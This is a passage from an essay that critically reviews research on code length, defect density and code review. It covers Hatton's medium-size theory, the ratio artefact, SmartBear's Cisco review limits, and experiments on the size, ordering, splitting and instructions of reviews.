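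They largely followed the code's existing structure when choosing where to cut. Of the 142 new functions, 108 began at an `if` or a `try`. Braver and Feitelson point out that this is the easiest way to divide code, because it doesn't require understanding what the code does. Extraction tools often collect the lines that affect a particular variable instead.

A block inside an `if` may use five variables from the code around it and change two of them. If it is extracted unchanged, it becomes a function with five inputs and two results, which a reader has to match up at every call. The function could still be only ten lines long and pass any of the limits in this section.

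## Whether defects point to a best size for a piece of code

In 1997 the British computer scientist Les Hatton argued that shorter code is more reliable only down to a certain size. He found that very small pieces of code had a higher defect density, usually given as defects found per 1,000 lines, than medium-sized ones. Limits on function length assume that shorter code is safer, but if Hatton was right, a team that cuts its code into 20-line functions is adding defects.

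### Hatton's case for medium-sized components

Hatton gathered defect counts for software components written in several languages. A component could be a single routine or a package of related routines, depending on the data. In the Ada and assembly-language data, defect density fell as components grew to about 200 to 400 lines, then rose again.

Hatton's explanation, which Branwen (2012) quotes at length in *Software errors and working memory*, is based on the limits of human memory. Short-term memory holds about seven items, which people keep fresh by rehearsing them. Hatton argued that programmers make the fewest mistakes with a component that just fits in short-term memory. With a larger one, they have to keep fetching parts from long-term memory, which is more error-prone. In his model, defects grow with the logarithm of a component's size until short-term memory is full, so each extra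 line adds fewer defects than the one before. After that, they grow roughly with the square of the size.

Hatton applied the logarithmic formula to a 1,000-line job. Five 200-line components would have 5 × ln(200) defects, or about 26, while fifty 20-line components would have 50 × ln(20), or about 150. But the same formula gives no defects for a thousand one-line components, because ln(1) is 0, so it can't be right for the smallest sizes. A year later, he wrote that any approach that breaks a system into large numbers of small components is "fundamentally wrong".

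The theory explains defects in large components better than defects in small ones. Hatton suggested that programmers don't rehearse the connections between a very small component and its neighbours. Pipitone (2009), who reviewed the article in a blog post titled *Paper*, liked the attempt to explain the data but found this part vague and unconvincing. Seven items are also far fewer than 200 lines, so each item would have to stand for nearly 30 lines of code.

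### How division makes the curve fall

Defect density can fall with length even if every line is equally risky. Suppose a function of L lines has D = a + bL defects, where b is the number each line adds and a is a fixed number that every function has, whatever its length. Dividing by L gives a density of b + a/L, which shrinks as L grows. With a = 1 and b = 0.01, the results are:

| Lines | Defects | Defects per 1,000 lines |
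|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 100 | 2 | 20 |
| 200 | 3 | 15 |
| 400 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 11 |

Each extra line adds 0.01 defects whatever the function's length, but the shortest function has nearly three times the defect density of the longest because the fixed defect is spread over fewer lines. The same arithmetic applies to the Cisco review data behind SmartBear's 400-line limit.

El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues made this objection in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software* (2000, journal version 2002). They illustrate it with lung cancer, whose death rate rises steadily with the number of packs smoked per day. Dividing that rate by the number of packs produces a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at 0.75 packs. Interpreting this curve the way Hatton interpreted his data would imply that people who smoke less than 0.75 packs a day should smoke more.

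El-Emam and colleagues also cite a formula by Chayes that gives the correlation between size and defect density when size and defects are unrelated. If the two vary by the same proportion around their averages, the correlation is about −0.71. They also mention a simulation that found a negative correlation in every case, but that can't be a general law, because density would rise with size if defects grew with the square of length.

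The smoking comparison is unfair to Hatton in one respect. A smoker can cut down, but a team that splits a function still has to write the same amount of code, so the total number of defects depends on density. In the example above, 1,000 lines would have 11 defects as one function, 15 as five functions and 60 as fifty. If every function does bring a fixed risk, such as a mistake in how other code calls it, then splitting adds defects whether or not memory plays a part.

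Hatton doubted that mistakes of this kind explained his results. Ada forces the two sides of a call to match, and the reusable components in a numerical library he had studied were also highly consistent, but small components did badly in both the Ada code and the library.

The fixed number can also come from the way researchers count. If they leave out components with no defects, every remaining component has at least one, however short it is. Shape of Code's *Optimal function length* (2023) reproduces figures that Basili and Perricone published in 1984 for a Fortran program of about 90,000 lines. Among modules with errors, those of up to 50 lines had 65.0 errors per 1,000 lines and those of more than 200 lines had 9.7. Among all modules, the figures were 16.0 and 6.4. Leaving out the error-free modules increased the difference from 2.5-fold to nearly sevenfold, but error density still fell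 with size when they were included.

The post makes the same complaint about Withrow's 1990 study of Ada packages, one of the main sources for a U-shaped curve. It reports that Withrow left out the 62% of packages with no errors and found the lowest density, 1.8 errors per 1,000 lines, in packages of 159 to 251 lines. These claims conflict, because any package of that size with an error has a density of at least about 4. Either the 1.8 figure includes error-free packages or Withrow counted lines in two different ways, so the criticism is weaker for this study than for the Fortran figures.

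Better data could separate a real effect of size from the arithmetic. Researchers could plot the total number of defects, not defects per line, against length and include every component that had none. If memory were the cause, the curve would bend upwards at around 200 to 400 lines. To test whether the fixed risk is real, they could record which defects came from the connections between functions, or compare the same job done in one piece and in several. The closest comparison here, between split and unsplit Java methods in the previous section, found almost no difference in bug fixes, which suggests that the fixed risk of an extra Java method is small.

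### Looking for a threshold

Whether defects increase sharply above a certain size can be tested without dividing by length. El-Emam and colleagues tested this in three commercial systems, counting only defects that had caused failures in actual use. They fitted two models to each system. In the first, the chance that a class has a defect rises steadily with its size. In the second, the chance stays flat up to a threshold and then rises. A threshold would count as real if the second model fitted significantly better.

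| System | Classes | Classes with defects | Size measured in | Best-fitting threshold | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ telecommunications system | 83 | 53 | Statements | 671 | 0.13 |
| C++ communications framework | 174 | 70 | Lines | 3 | None |
| Java word processor | 69 | 27 | Methods | 1 | None |
| Java word processor | 69 | 27 | Attributes (stored values) | 39 | 0.53 |

The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least this large if there were no threshold, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Where the table gives no p-value, the best threshold was the size of the smallest class, so the two models were identical. El-Emam and colleagues concluded that the results were "unambiguous" and that there was no threshold.

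That is too strong for what they tested. The 39-attribute threshold had only two classes above it, and the researchers call that model unstable. In the first C++ system, the threshold model fit somewhat better, but 83 classes are too few to tell a modest improvement from chance. Half the classes in the C++ framework had fewer than 42 lines, so the data contain little evidence about the sizes at which Hatton expected trouble. Nobody measured the word processor in lines. The researchers also acknowledge that all the classes might have been above a true threshold. The study found no support for a threshold, but it could easily have missed one at a few hundred lines.

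The risk of a defect rose steadily with size in all three systems. In the framework, an extra 100 lines multiplied the odds of a defect by about 2.9. In the other C++ system, an extra 100 statements multiplied them by about 1.2. If the risk rises steadily, no limit separates safe code from unsafe, including the 24 lines recommended for Java methods. El-Emam and colleagues point out that a high limit would still pick out the riskiest classes.

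Koru and colleagues avoided the division problem differently, by modelling how often a class of a given size received a defect fix. They used the histories of ten programs in KOffice, an open-source office suite. In *Replicating and Re-evaluating the Theory of Relative Defect-Proneness*, Syer, Nagappan and colleagues (2014) repeated the analysis and got the same results. The rate of fixes was proportional to class size raised to a power between 0.41 and 0.84. At a power of 0.6, doubling the size of a class multiplies its rate of fixes by about 1.5, so the rate per line falls by about a quarter.

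This pattern supports half of Hatton's claim. Smaller classes had more defect fixes per line, but no size was best, because density kept falling as classes grew. Syer and colleagues then tried the model on four much larger programs, Chrome, Eclipse, Firefox and NetBeans. It did not fit any of them, because no single power described the relationship across the whole range of sizes.

A low defect density in large components may also mean that many of their defects haven't been found. Testers may cover a smaller share of a large module, and code that never runs can't cause a reported failure.

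### Length and the other metrics

Longer code tends to have more defects, so any metric that rises with length will appear to predict them, an effect called confounding. Suppose a program has 100 large classes, 40% of them with a defect, and 100 small classes, 10% of them with a defect. Of these, 80 large classes and 20 small ones depend heavily on other classes, but this dependence doesn't affect their risk. A researcher who ignores size will find defects in 34 of the 100 heavily dependent classes and 16 of the 100 others, and may conclude that dependence doubles the risk.

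*The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics* (Wilson, 2011) describes a 2001 study of a C++ telecommunications framework by El Emam and colleagues. The metrics that researchers had expected to predict defects did so at first, but none was associated with defects once the study took size into account. Wilson adds that Herraiz and Hassan reached a similar conclusion with a larger collection of open-source C code, where complexity metrics were so closely correlated with lines of code that they added nothing.

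Taking size into account can also hide a real effect, because adding a branch almost always adds lines. Capping the library fine, for example, added one decision point and four lines. If the extra branch causes a defect, a statistical model that includes length may attribute the defect to the extra lines. Evanco objected in 2003 that including size as a separate variable makes these models internally inconsistent.

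Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) returned to the question in *Does class size matter?* with 23 systems, where the 2001 study had used one. They tested how much of the link between each of seven metrics and defects passes through class size, and recalculated each estimate on many random resamples of the data to see how far it might vary by chance. Size consistently explained part of the link only for coupling, the number of other classes that a class is connected to. For the other metrics, the result varied by system. The researchers advise teams to check their own data before deciding whether to control for size.

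This weakens the rule that researchers must always control for size, but it doesn't show that the other metrics are better than a line count. A metric unrelated to defects would also pass the test, because it would have no detectable link for size to explain. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013) studied five releases of a large telecommunications system and found that size itself was not a useful predictor of which modules had defects.

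Part of the disagreement comes from the unit that researchers measure. *Evidence is All We Need* (Chowdhury, Kidwai and Asaduzzaman, 2024) describes both sides. Gil and Lalouche found that size was the only useful code metric for predicting future maintenance, while Landman and colleagues argued that this applies mainly to files and classes. A class contains many methods, so its number of branches tends to rise with its length. Individual methods of the same length vary much more, since one 30-line method may set 30 values in a row and another may contain a dozen conditions.

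Landman and colleagues' result shows that cyclomatic complexity measures something besides length in a single method. It doesn't show whether that extra information helps to predict trouble, which researchers can test by trying to predict which methods will need the most work.

### Predicting trouble from a method's first version

Chowdhury, whose study of change-prone Java methods appeared in the previous section, followed 407,202 methods in 45 projects through each method's first five years. He called a method "monstrous" if it was in the top 20% of its project for the amount of text changed, and "good" if it never changed. No single metric identified the monstrous methods well. Length had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the amount of text changed, and cyclomatic complexity had one of 0.30.

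He then trained five kinds of machine-learning model on 17 metrics taken from each method's first version and tested them on nine projects not used in training. About 75% of the methods the models flagged were monstrous (the precision), and the models flagged about 80% of the monstrous methods (the recall). When he removed the metrics most closely correlated with length, including cyclomatic complexity, but kept length itself, a score that combines precision and recall fell from 0.78 to between 0.73 and 0.76. Complexity therefore seems to add a little information beyond length at the level of a single method, which is consistent with Landman and colleagues' argument.

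The 75% precision would be lower in practice. The models did poorly at first, so Chowdhury removed every method that was neither monstrous nor good, about 36% of the total. A team using such a tool can't do that, because it doesn't yet know which methods they are. If the models flagged these methods only as often as they flagged the good ones, precision would fall to about 62% by a rough calculation. It would probably fall further, since many of the removed methods resembled the monstrous ones.

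Chowdhury also read 100 methods that had changed much more or less than their size and complexity would predict. Of the 50 that were small and simple but changed a great deal, 20 had been unfinished when the programmer first added them. Another ten were probably errors by the software that traced each method's history. Of the 50 that were long and complicated but never changed, 18 set up configurations and 15 were algorithms such as sorting, which programmers had no reason to change once they were finished.

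Part of the overlap that Chowdhury found between change-prone methods and bugs is automatic, because fixing a bug changes the method. In *The Repeat Offenders* (2025), Friesen, Morton-Salmon and colleagues tried to predict bugs directly, by identifying methods that would need more than one bug fix in their first five years. They collected more than 1.25 million Java methods from 98 projects and kept 691,610 that had at least five years of history.

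The number of such methods depended heavily on what counted as a bug fix. When the researchers accepted any change whose message contained a bug-related word, 6.63% of methods had at least two fixes. When they required stricter wording and no more than five changed methods, the share fell to 0.17%. When they accepted only changes to a single method, it fell to 0.04%, or 287 methods.

In their first versions, these methods were longer, less readable and more complex than the rest, and the differences were usually large by the convention used for Cliff's delta. Yet the models, trained on 14 metrics, predicted these methods badly. With the 0.17% definition, precision was below 25% in about three quarters of the projects, although recall was above 50% in about 90% of them.

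Prediction can be poor despite a large average difference because the target is so rare. In a project of 10,000 methods, 0.17% is 17 methods. A model that caught 14 of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 500 false alarms.

Friesen and colleagues also read 265 of the repeatedly buggy methods. They judged 58% to have confusing control flow and 35% to be unusually long, but they did not read a matching set of methods without repeated bugs, so they can't say how unusual those features are. Later changes to the methods introduced more than 45% of the bugs. Measuring the original code could not have detected these bugs, so the researchers recommend adding each method's change history to the models.

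## How much code a reviewer can check at once

Even a change made up of short functions can be too large to review well. SmartBear advises reviewing 200 to 400 lines at a time, a limit it based mainly on a plot of defect density against the number of lines under review at Cisco. As the previous section explained, defect density can fall as reviews get larger just because it is divided by size, so the case for the limit depends on how much of the fall has another cause.

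### The reviews at Cisco

The study covered ten months of work, ending in May 2006, on MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing system. The 50 developers worked on three continents, and colleagues had to review every change before it went into the main program. They used SmartBear's Code Collaborator, which showed the old and new code side by side and recorded the number of lines and the time spent. They held no review meetings, and an author could not submit a change until all its reviewers agreed that no defects remained.

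The developers completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines a review. That is more than three times the limit SmartBear later recommended, so either a few reviews were very large or large ones were common.

Defects were harder to count than lines. Conley explains in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post about the relevant chapter of SmartBear's book, that the company did not fully trust the defects logged in its tool, so it analysed the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews. It defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a request for a clearer comment counted as much as a wrong result.

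The line counts included comments. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that he counts every line in a file because reviewers often find problems in comments. A change of 400 lines by this count may have far fewer than 400 SLOC.

On average, reviewers found 32 defects per 1,000 lines. They found none in 61% of the sampled reviews, and in the others the defect density was spread evenly from 10 to 130. Density fell sharply once a review went above 200 lines, and a caption in Smart Bear's white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* describes it as almost zero after 400.

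SmartBear also plotted density against review rate, the number of lines inspected per hour. Reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Above 450 lines an hour, density was below average in 87% of reviews. This is less striking given that roughly 68% of all reviews were below average. That estimate combines the 61% that found nothing with nearly a fifth of the rest, assuming their densities were spread evenly between 10 and 130.

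### What survives the ratio problem

A reviewer who always asked for two corrections, whatever the size of the change, would produce a curve much like SmartBear's, with 40 defects per 1,000 lines in a 50-line change and 5 per 1,000 in a 400-line change. That reviewer would still do worse on large changes, because 400 lines almost certainly contain more mistakes than 50. SmartBear tells teams to expect 20 to 30 defects per 1,000 lines of mature code and at least 50 in new code. If reviewers found a constant share of these, density would level off well above zero. A curve that falls almost to zero means that reviewers found hardly any more defects in larger changes, and this part of SmartBear's claim holds despite the ratio problem.

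The pattern in SmartBear's chart may mean that reviewers skimmed the large changes, as SmartBear believes, or that those changes contained few defects. A programmer who moves a folder of old code or imports somebody else's library can produce thousands of lines that need few corrections. SmartBear did not check which defects remained after review, so the chart can't distinguish between these explanations.

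SmartBear took low defect density as a sign of poor reviewing in large changes, but as a sign of good code in changes that the author had annotated before review. About 15% of the reviews had such notes, and reviewers found barely any defects in those reviews. SmartBear considered whether the notes had made reviewers complacent. After reading a sample of the reviews and seeing reviewers argue with the notes, it concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley finds complacency more believable.

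The speed limit has a similar problem. According to Conley, SmartBear also reported that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, whatever the size of the review. If so, defect density depends only on how many lines they covered in the hour.

| Lines per hour | Defects per 1,000 lines, at 15 defects an hour |
|---|---|
| 300 | 50 |
| 400 | 37.5 |
| 450 | 33.3 |
| 500 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 15 |

The figures in the table fall below the study's average of 32 at about 470 lines an hour, close to the speed at which SmartBear saw reviewers drop below average. If the average had been 25, the same reviewers would have dropped below it at 600 lines an hour. The table shows no speed at which reading suddenly becomes too fast, but it gives a reason to read slowly, because a reviewer would find twice as many defects in 200 lines in an hour as in half an hour, provided there are that many to find.

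"Constant" also overstates the evidence, which is that 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour, a figure that includes all the reviews that found none.

SmartBear's publications give different limits for how much code a reviewer can check at once. Its summary on AgileConnection calls 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum, and the book recommends 100 to 300. In the white paper, SmartBear expects performance to drop after 300 to 600. The summary says that the data show "exactly where the boundary is" between an acceptable amount of code and too much, but a smooth curve drawn from 300 reviews probably can't place the boundary more exactly than these ranges do.

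### Sixty minutes and 70 to 90%

SmartBear partly inferred its third limit, of 60 minutes, from the other two. The AgileConnection summary argues that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once, or faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. This does not follow, because someone who spends two hours on 400 lines is reading at 200 lines an hour and breaks neither rule. Together, the two rules set a minimum time for a 400-line review but no maximum.

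The limit has some other support. Conley reports that SmartBear saw effectiveness fall steeply after about an hour, and the company says many other studies agree. But if reviewers stopped finding defects after an hour, long reviews should have found fewer defects per hour than short ones, and SmartBear said the hourly rate did not vary with external factors. Fagan's limit was two hours.

SmartBear makes a bolder claim in *Best Practices for Code Review*, that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70% to 90% of the defects. The white paper has the same figure, but neither it nor this page gives a source. The figure can't come from the Cisco reviews, because nobody knew how many defects that code contained. The white paper defines defect density as the number found, "not how many there are". The figure is also missing from the results on AgileConnection and from the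 conclusions that Conley quotes.

SmartBear's rule of thumb doesn't give the total number of defects either. Finding 32 defects per 1,000 lines would be a yield of 64% if the code had 50 per 1,000 lines, but an impossible 107% if it had 30.

### Reading speed and the share of defects found

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, could estimate the share of defects that reviews caught. They used two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, from the Personal Software Process, a method taught in courses where programmers write a series of programs. Programmers review their own design and code, then compile and test the program, and log the defects they find at each step. The log therefore shows which defects the reviews missed and testing later found.

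Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less caught nearly two thirds of the design defects and more than half of the code defects. These shares are probably slightly too high, because the total would omit any defect that no later step exposed. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also uses data from these courses, reports that programmers caught 53% of design defects in design review.

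Kemerer and Paulk controlled for several other factors that might explain the effect of speed. In his earlier dissertation, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005), Paulk found that a programmer's ability and the size of the program significantly affected quality, while years of experience and the choice of programming language did not. He also found that people who reviewed consistently might still read faster than recommended.

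The reviewers in these courses wrote the code themselves, so their speed is hard to apply to pull requests. A colleague has to spend part of the hour working out what the code is for, so 200 lines an hour may be too fast. But a colleague may notice a wrong assumption that the author has held all along.

Even if speed made no difference, slow reviews would still find more defects, because writing up each defect slows the review. Suppose that a reviewer needs 30 minutes to read 200 lines, which is 400 lines an hour. If the code contains ten defects and each takes three minutes to write up, the review takes an hour and the rate falls to 200. This could affect the Cisco chart as well as the course data, and removing the effect would require an experiment in which some reviewers were told to read quickly and others slowly.

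The rates advised for formal inspection are slower than SmartBear's. Fagan's rate is 150 lines an hour, while SmartBear prefers 300 and tolerates 500. SmartBear's book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, describes Fagan's procedure as covering up to 250 lines. At his rate, that takes an hour and 40 minutes, which is within his two-hour limit.

SmartBear says lightweight reviews in its tool take less than a fifth of the time of formal ones and find just as many defects. However, it did not run formal inspections at Cisco and instead compared its figures with published studies of other software. It also counted any change prompted by a review as a defect, so similar defect densities do not show that the two methods catch similar numbers of real errors.

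### An experiment with known defects

In real reviews, larger changes contain more defects, so reviewers can find more in total and still miss a larger share. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), suggest this is why Rigby and colleagues found that reviewers of open-source software detected more defects in larger changes.

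Baum and colleagues planted realistic defects in three real changes to jEdit, a text editor written in Java. The defects ranged from misspelled messages to a fault that could make the program stall. Fifty people, nearly all professional developers, reviewed the small change and then the two large ones in a web browser. None had contributed to jEdit. The researchers set no time limit and asked them to look only for errors in what the code did.

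| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| Defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average number found | 1.76 (59%) | 3.16 (35%) | 3.50 (35%) |
| Average time, minutes | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| Lines per hour, from the averages | 219 | 1,233 | 520 |

Change B was within SmartBear's range of 200 to 400 lines, and reviewers found only about a third of its defects. They found the same share in change A, which had twice as many lines, while reading more than twice as fast. They must have been looking at the code to find that many, although SmartBear says that above 1,000 lines an hour the reviewer probably "isn't actually looking at the code at all". Change A consisted largely of moved code, which is quick to read, while B had more complicated logic. The number of lines is therefore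 a poor guide to how much work reviewing a change takes, even when comparing two changes to the same program.

The hourly rate was not constant either. Reviewers found 15.7 defects an hour in the small change and 9.5 in the large ones.

The 59% and 35% also depend on how well the planted defects were hidden. For a fairer comparison, the researchers put the same kind of mistake once in the small change and twice in change A. The mistake was a method call with its two inputs in the wrong order, such as `lend(book, member)` for a function defined as `lend(member, book)`. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) noticed the swap. Of the 25 who had change A as their first large review, 9 (36%) noticed one of its two swaps and 8 (32%) noticed the other. Everyone in this group who caught a swap in change A had also caught the one in the small change.

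This is the best evidence in this section that reviewers miss more in larger changes, but some of the difference could be tiredness, because the small review also served as practice and so always came first. The researchers think tiredness played no major role, since reviewers caught the swaps about as often when change A came second as when it came first. But reviewers spent less time on the last review, about 21 minutes, down from 30 on the one before.

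The people who finished were probably better reviewers than most. Of the 92 who started, 37 quit during one of the large reviews, and on average they had done worse on the small change and had less practice at reviewing. If they had stayed, the drop from the small change to the large ones might have been steeper.

The experiment also tested SmartBear's explanation for why size matters, which is that the brain can process only so much information at a time. If so, people with more working memory, which holds information while they use it, should cope better with more code. Forty-five participants took a working-memory test in which they memorised letters while doing sums.

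Their scores were not related to the total number of defects found (Kendall correlation of 0.05). They were modestly related (0.24) to the number of "delocalized" defects found, which a reader can find only by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. The swapped inputs are an example, because the call looks fine until the reader checks the definition. For all other defects, the correlation was almost exactly zero.

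If large changes overload memory, the performance of people with low memory scores should also have dropped more when they moved from the small change to the large ones. Baum and colleagues looked for this effect and found nothing close to statistically significant. They could not tell whether reviewers had been overloaded or had decided to put in less effort. The difference matters because a smaller change would help an overloaded reviewer, while a hurried one might do as well on a large change with more time. Time was the strongest predictor of the number of defects found in the experiment. Each extra 15 minutes over the three reviews went with about one more defect, though here too, finding defects may have taken up the time.

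With these results, SmartBear's 70% to 90% can be set against studies that had some way of knowing the total.

| Reviews | Share of defects found | How the researchers knew the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fagan's design and code inspections | About two thirds | Errors found during development |
| Kemerer and Paulk, design, at most 200 lines an hour | Nearly two thirds | Programmers' own logs |
| Kemerer and Paulk, code, at most 200 lines an hour | More than half | Programmers' own logs |
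| Baum and colleagues, 31 lines | 59% | Planted and known defects |
| Baum and colleagues, 233 and 490 lines | 35% | Planted and known defects |

None of them reaches 70%. The last two rows cover single reviewers working on unfamiliar code, and two colleagues who know the system might do better.

### Change size in 330,343 pull requests

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, measured change size in files instead of lines. They collected 330,343 multi-file pull requests that 182 open-source projects had reviewed and accepted. If the next pull request to change a file fixed a bug in it, they counted the file as having a latent bug that the first review had missed. Like Chowdhury and colleagues, they recognised bug fixes by keywords in the programmer's message.

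Latent bugs were most common in very small and very large changes. The rate was above 60% for files in pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with twenty or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give the reviewer too little context and very large ones demand too much attention. They warn teams not to treat ten files as an ideal. The overall relationship between change size and latent bugs was weak (0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1).

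The low figure at ten files is hard to explain by context and attention alone, because it is so far below the overall rate of 57.5%. The analysis pools all the projects, so one or two busy ones with a routine type of update that touches ten files could produce the dip. The rate in very small changes may also be high because many of them are probably bug fixes in code that keeps needing repairs, which makes the next change more likely to be a fix however well the reviewer read the first.

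Later bug fixes are a rough proxy for missed defects. Suppose three pull requests change the library's fines file, one after another. The first adds the cap on fines and contains the defect from the first section, the second renames a variable, and the third fixes the cap. The method checks only whether the next change to the file is a bug fix, so it counts the first review as clean, although that review missed the defect, and counts the second as having missed one. It also has the weaknesses of keyword counts described in the first section.

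Rahman and colleagues checked 384 messages by hand and found that their keywords nearly always identified bug fixes correctly. That check can't show whether the defect was already in the earlier pull request or whether a reviewer could have seen it.

The 57.5% also covers only files that a later pull request changed again, so it does not mean that reviewers missed defects in more than half of the files they read. The numbers of small, medium and large pull requests in the study imply at least 1.7 million changed files. Of these, 756,814 entered the calculation and 435,087 counted as having a latent bug, which is at most about a quarter of all the changed files.

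The study's evidence on reviewers' attention is more direct. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The reductions multiply, so ten extra files leave about 40% of the original odds. If each file in a two-file change has a 50% chance of a comment, each file in a twelve-file change has about a 29% chance. Reviewers would then comment on three or four files instead of one, but they would leave eight or nine without a comment instead of one.

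A reviewer may read a file carefully without commenting on it, and large changes often include files that need no discussion. A comment also does not show that the reviewer found the defect. Files that later had a bug fix had 17% higher odds of a comment than other files. Rahman and colleagues describe this as a gap between attention and effectiveness, but the same pattern would appear if reviewers recognised risky code and commented on it. Without the comments, those files might have needed even more fixes.

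Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and the study also tested whether files further down the list had more latent bugs. The rate rose from 56.7% for the first file to 61.5% for the thirtieth. The difference is small, and files with latent bugs were on average only about a third of a place lower in the list than the others.

Some of the apparent effect of a file's position may come from the size of the pull request, because only pull requests with at least thirty files have a thirtieth file. Reviewers also don't always read files in the order listed. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 57.6% of reviewers said they didn't follow the alphabetical order. Experiments that move the same file up or down the list avoid both problems.

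## What helps a reviewer find more in the same change

In experiments, telling reviewers what kind of problem to look for had the largest effect on how many defects they found. Showing the faulty file first also helped, at least for one defect. Neither splitting a change into separate pull requests nor adding a checklist to the instructions helped. Comments from an AI tool made little difference in 2024, but newer models catch many bugs that human reviewers miss.

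### Which file comes first

Rahman and colleagues could not tell from their data whether files further down the list are reviewed less well because of their position or because of the size of the pull request. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) separated the two by having 106 people, most of them software developers, review the same change of five Java files with 44 to 63 lines each. The first and last files each contained a defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants.

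One defect was in a discount rule. The documentation specified 10% off for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 paid full price. The other was in the shipping cost calculation, where a missing `break` made the program apply the UK rate and then double the result.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
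|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Doubled shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The share of reviewers who found the discount defect fell by about 41% when the file came last, which is a 64% drop in the odds of finding it. The difference for the shipping cost defect could easily be chance. This is not good evidence that position matters for one kind of defect and not the other. By a rough calculation, a gap this large between the two effects would arise about one time in four if position mattered equally for both.

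Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of them said that a file's position had not influenced whether they found the defects. Reviewers are unlikely to correct for an effect they don't notice, so the author or the review tool would have to.

Reordering the files in a change probably shifts the reviewer's attention between them without increasing it. Moving the riskiest file to the top pushes other files down, where they get less time. Reordering therefore improves on alphabetical order only when someone has a reasonable idea of which file is riskiest.

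### One pull request or two

The usual remedy for a change that is too large is to split it. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught the same kind of mistake about twice as often in a small change as in a large one, but the small change also had less code to read. Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) kept the amount of code the same in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*.

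In one experiment, 28 professional developers and graduate students reviewed two unrelated changes to a small Java arcade game. One change gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other moved some logic that all the enemies used into one place. Together the changes came to about 100 lines in seven files, with three planted defects. Before the review, the participants added three features to the game so that they would know the code. Half of them then received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each.

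| | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time, minutes | 13.9 | 12.7 | 0.66 |

Reviewers who received the change split into two pull requests looked up more of the surrounding code and raised fewer false alarms, which saves the author from answering mistaken objections. But the false-alarm result is based on seven comments, and it was the only one of six comparisons of the reviewers' performance to reach statistical significance. The researchers did not adjust for the number of tests.

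Splitting the change did not help the reviewers find more defects, because both groups read the same 100 lines in about the same time, at roughly 430 to 470 lines an hour. Only one of the 28 people found the third defect. Splitting could help if it leads people to spend more time on each part, or if different people review the parts. It could also hide a defect in how two parts connect.

With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, its results are compatible with splitting leading reviewers to find anywhere from less than half as many defects to about a quarter more. The unsplit change was also well under SmartBear's limit, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a team breaks up a change of 1,000 lines. An earlier study by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues set out to replicate, found that students did better on review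 tasks in a similar amount of time when the changes were separated. Still, a rule that every large change must be split needs better evidence than this if its purpose is to catch more defects.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, most of them experienced developers, the same 160-line Java change, which let users register for a web service. The change had two security problems. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if the database reported an error, and it hashed stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

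Some reviewers received no special instructions. The rest learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and some of these also got a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions adapted from a widely used security guide, and the other had only the seven relevant to this change.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
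| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with 22 questions | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 questions | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues summarise the result as an eightfold increase in the odds of detection. With one sentence of instruction, the share of reviewers who found the logged password rose about fifteenfold, and the share who found the weak scrambling nearly tripled.

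The reviewers' explanations suggest why the instructions worked. Reviewers without instructions who missed the logged password most often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. Instructions can redirect attention but can't supply missing knowledge, which was the main reason reviewers gave for missing the weak scrambling, with or without instructions.

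The experiment does not show whether concentrating on security made reviewers miss ordinary errors, such as the doubled shipping cost, because the researchers had removed other problems from the code. That seems likely when time is limited, but an experiment by Spadini and colleagues, described by Fregnan and colleagues, points the other way. In it, 85 people reviewed code with or without an existing comment about one bug. The comment reminded reviewers of a kind of bug they don't usually look for, and it did not make them overlook other kinds.

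### Checklists and fixed strategies

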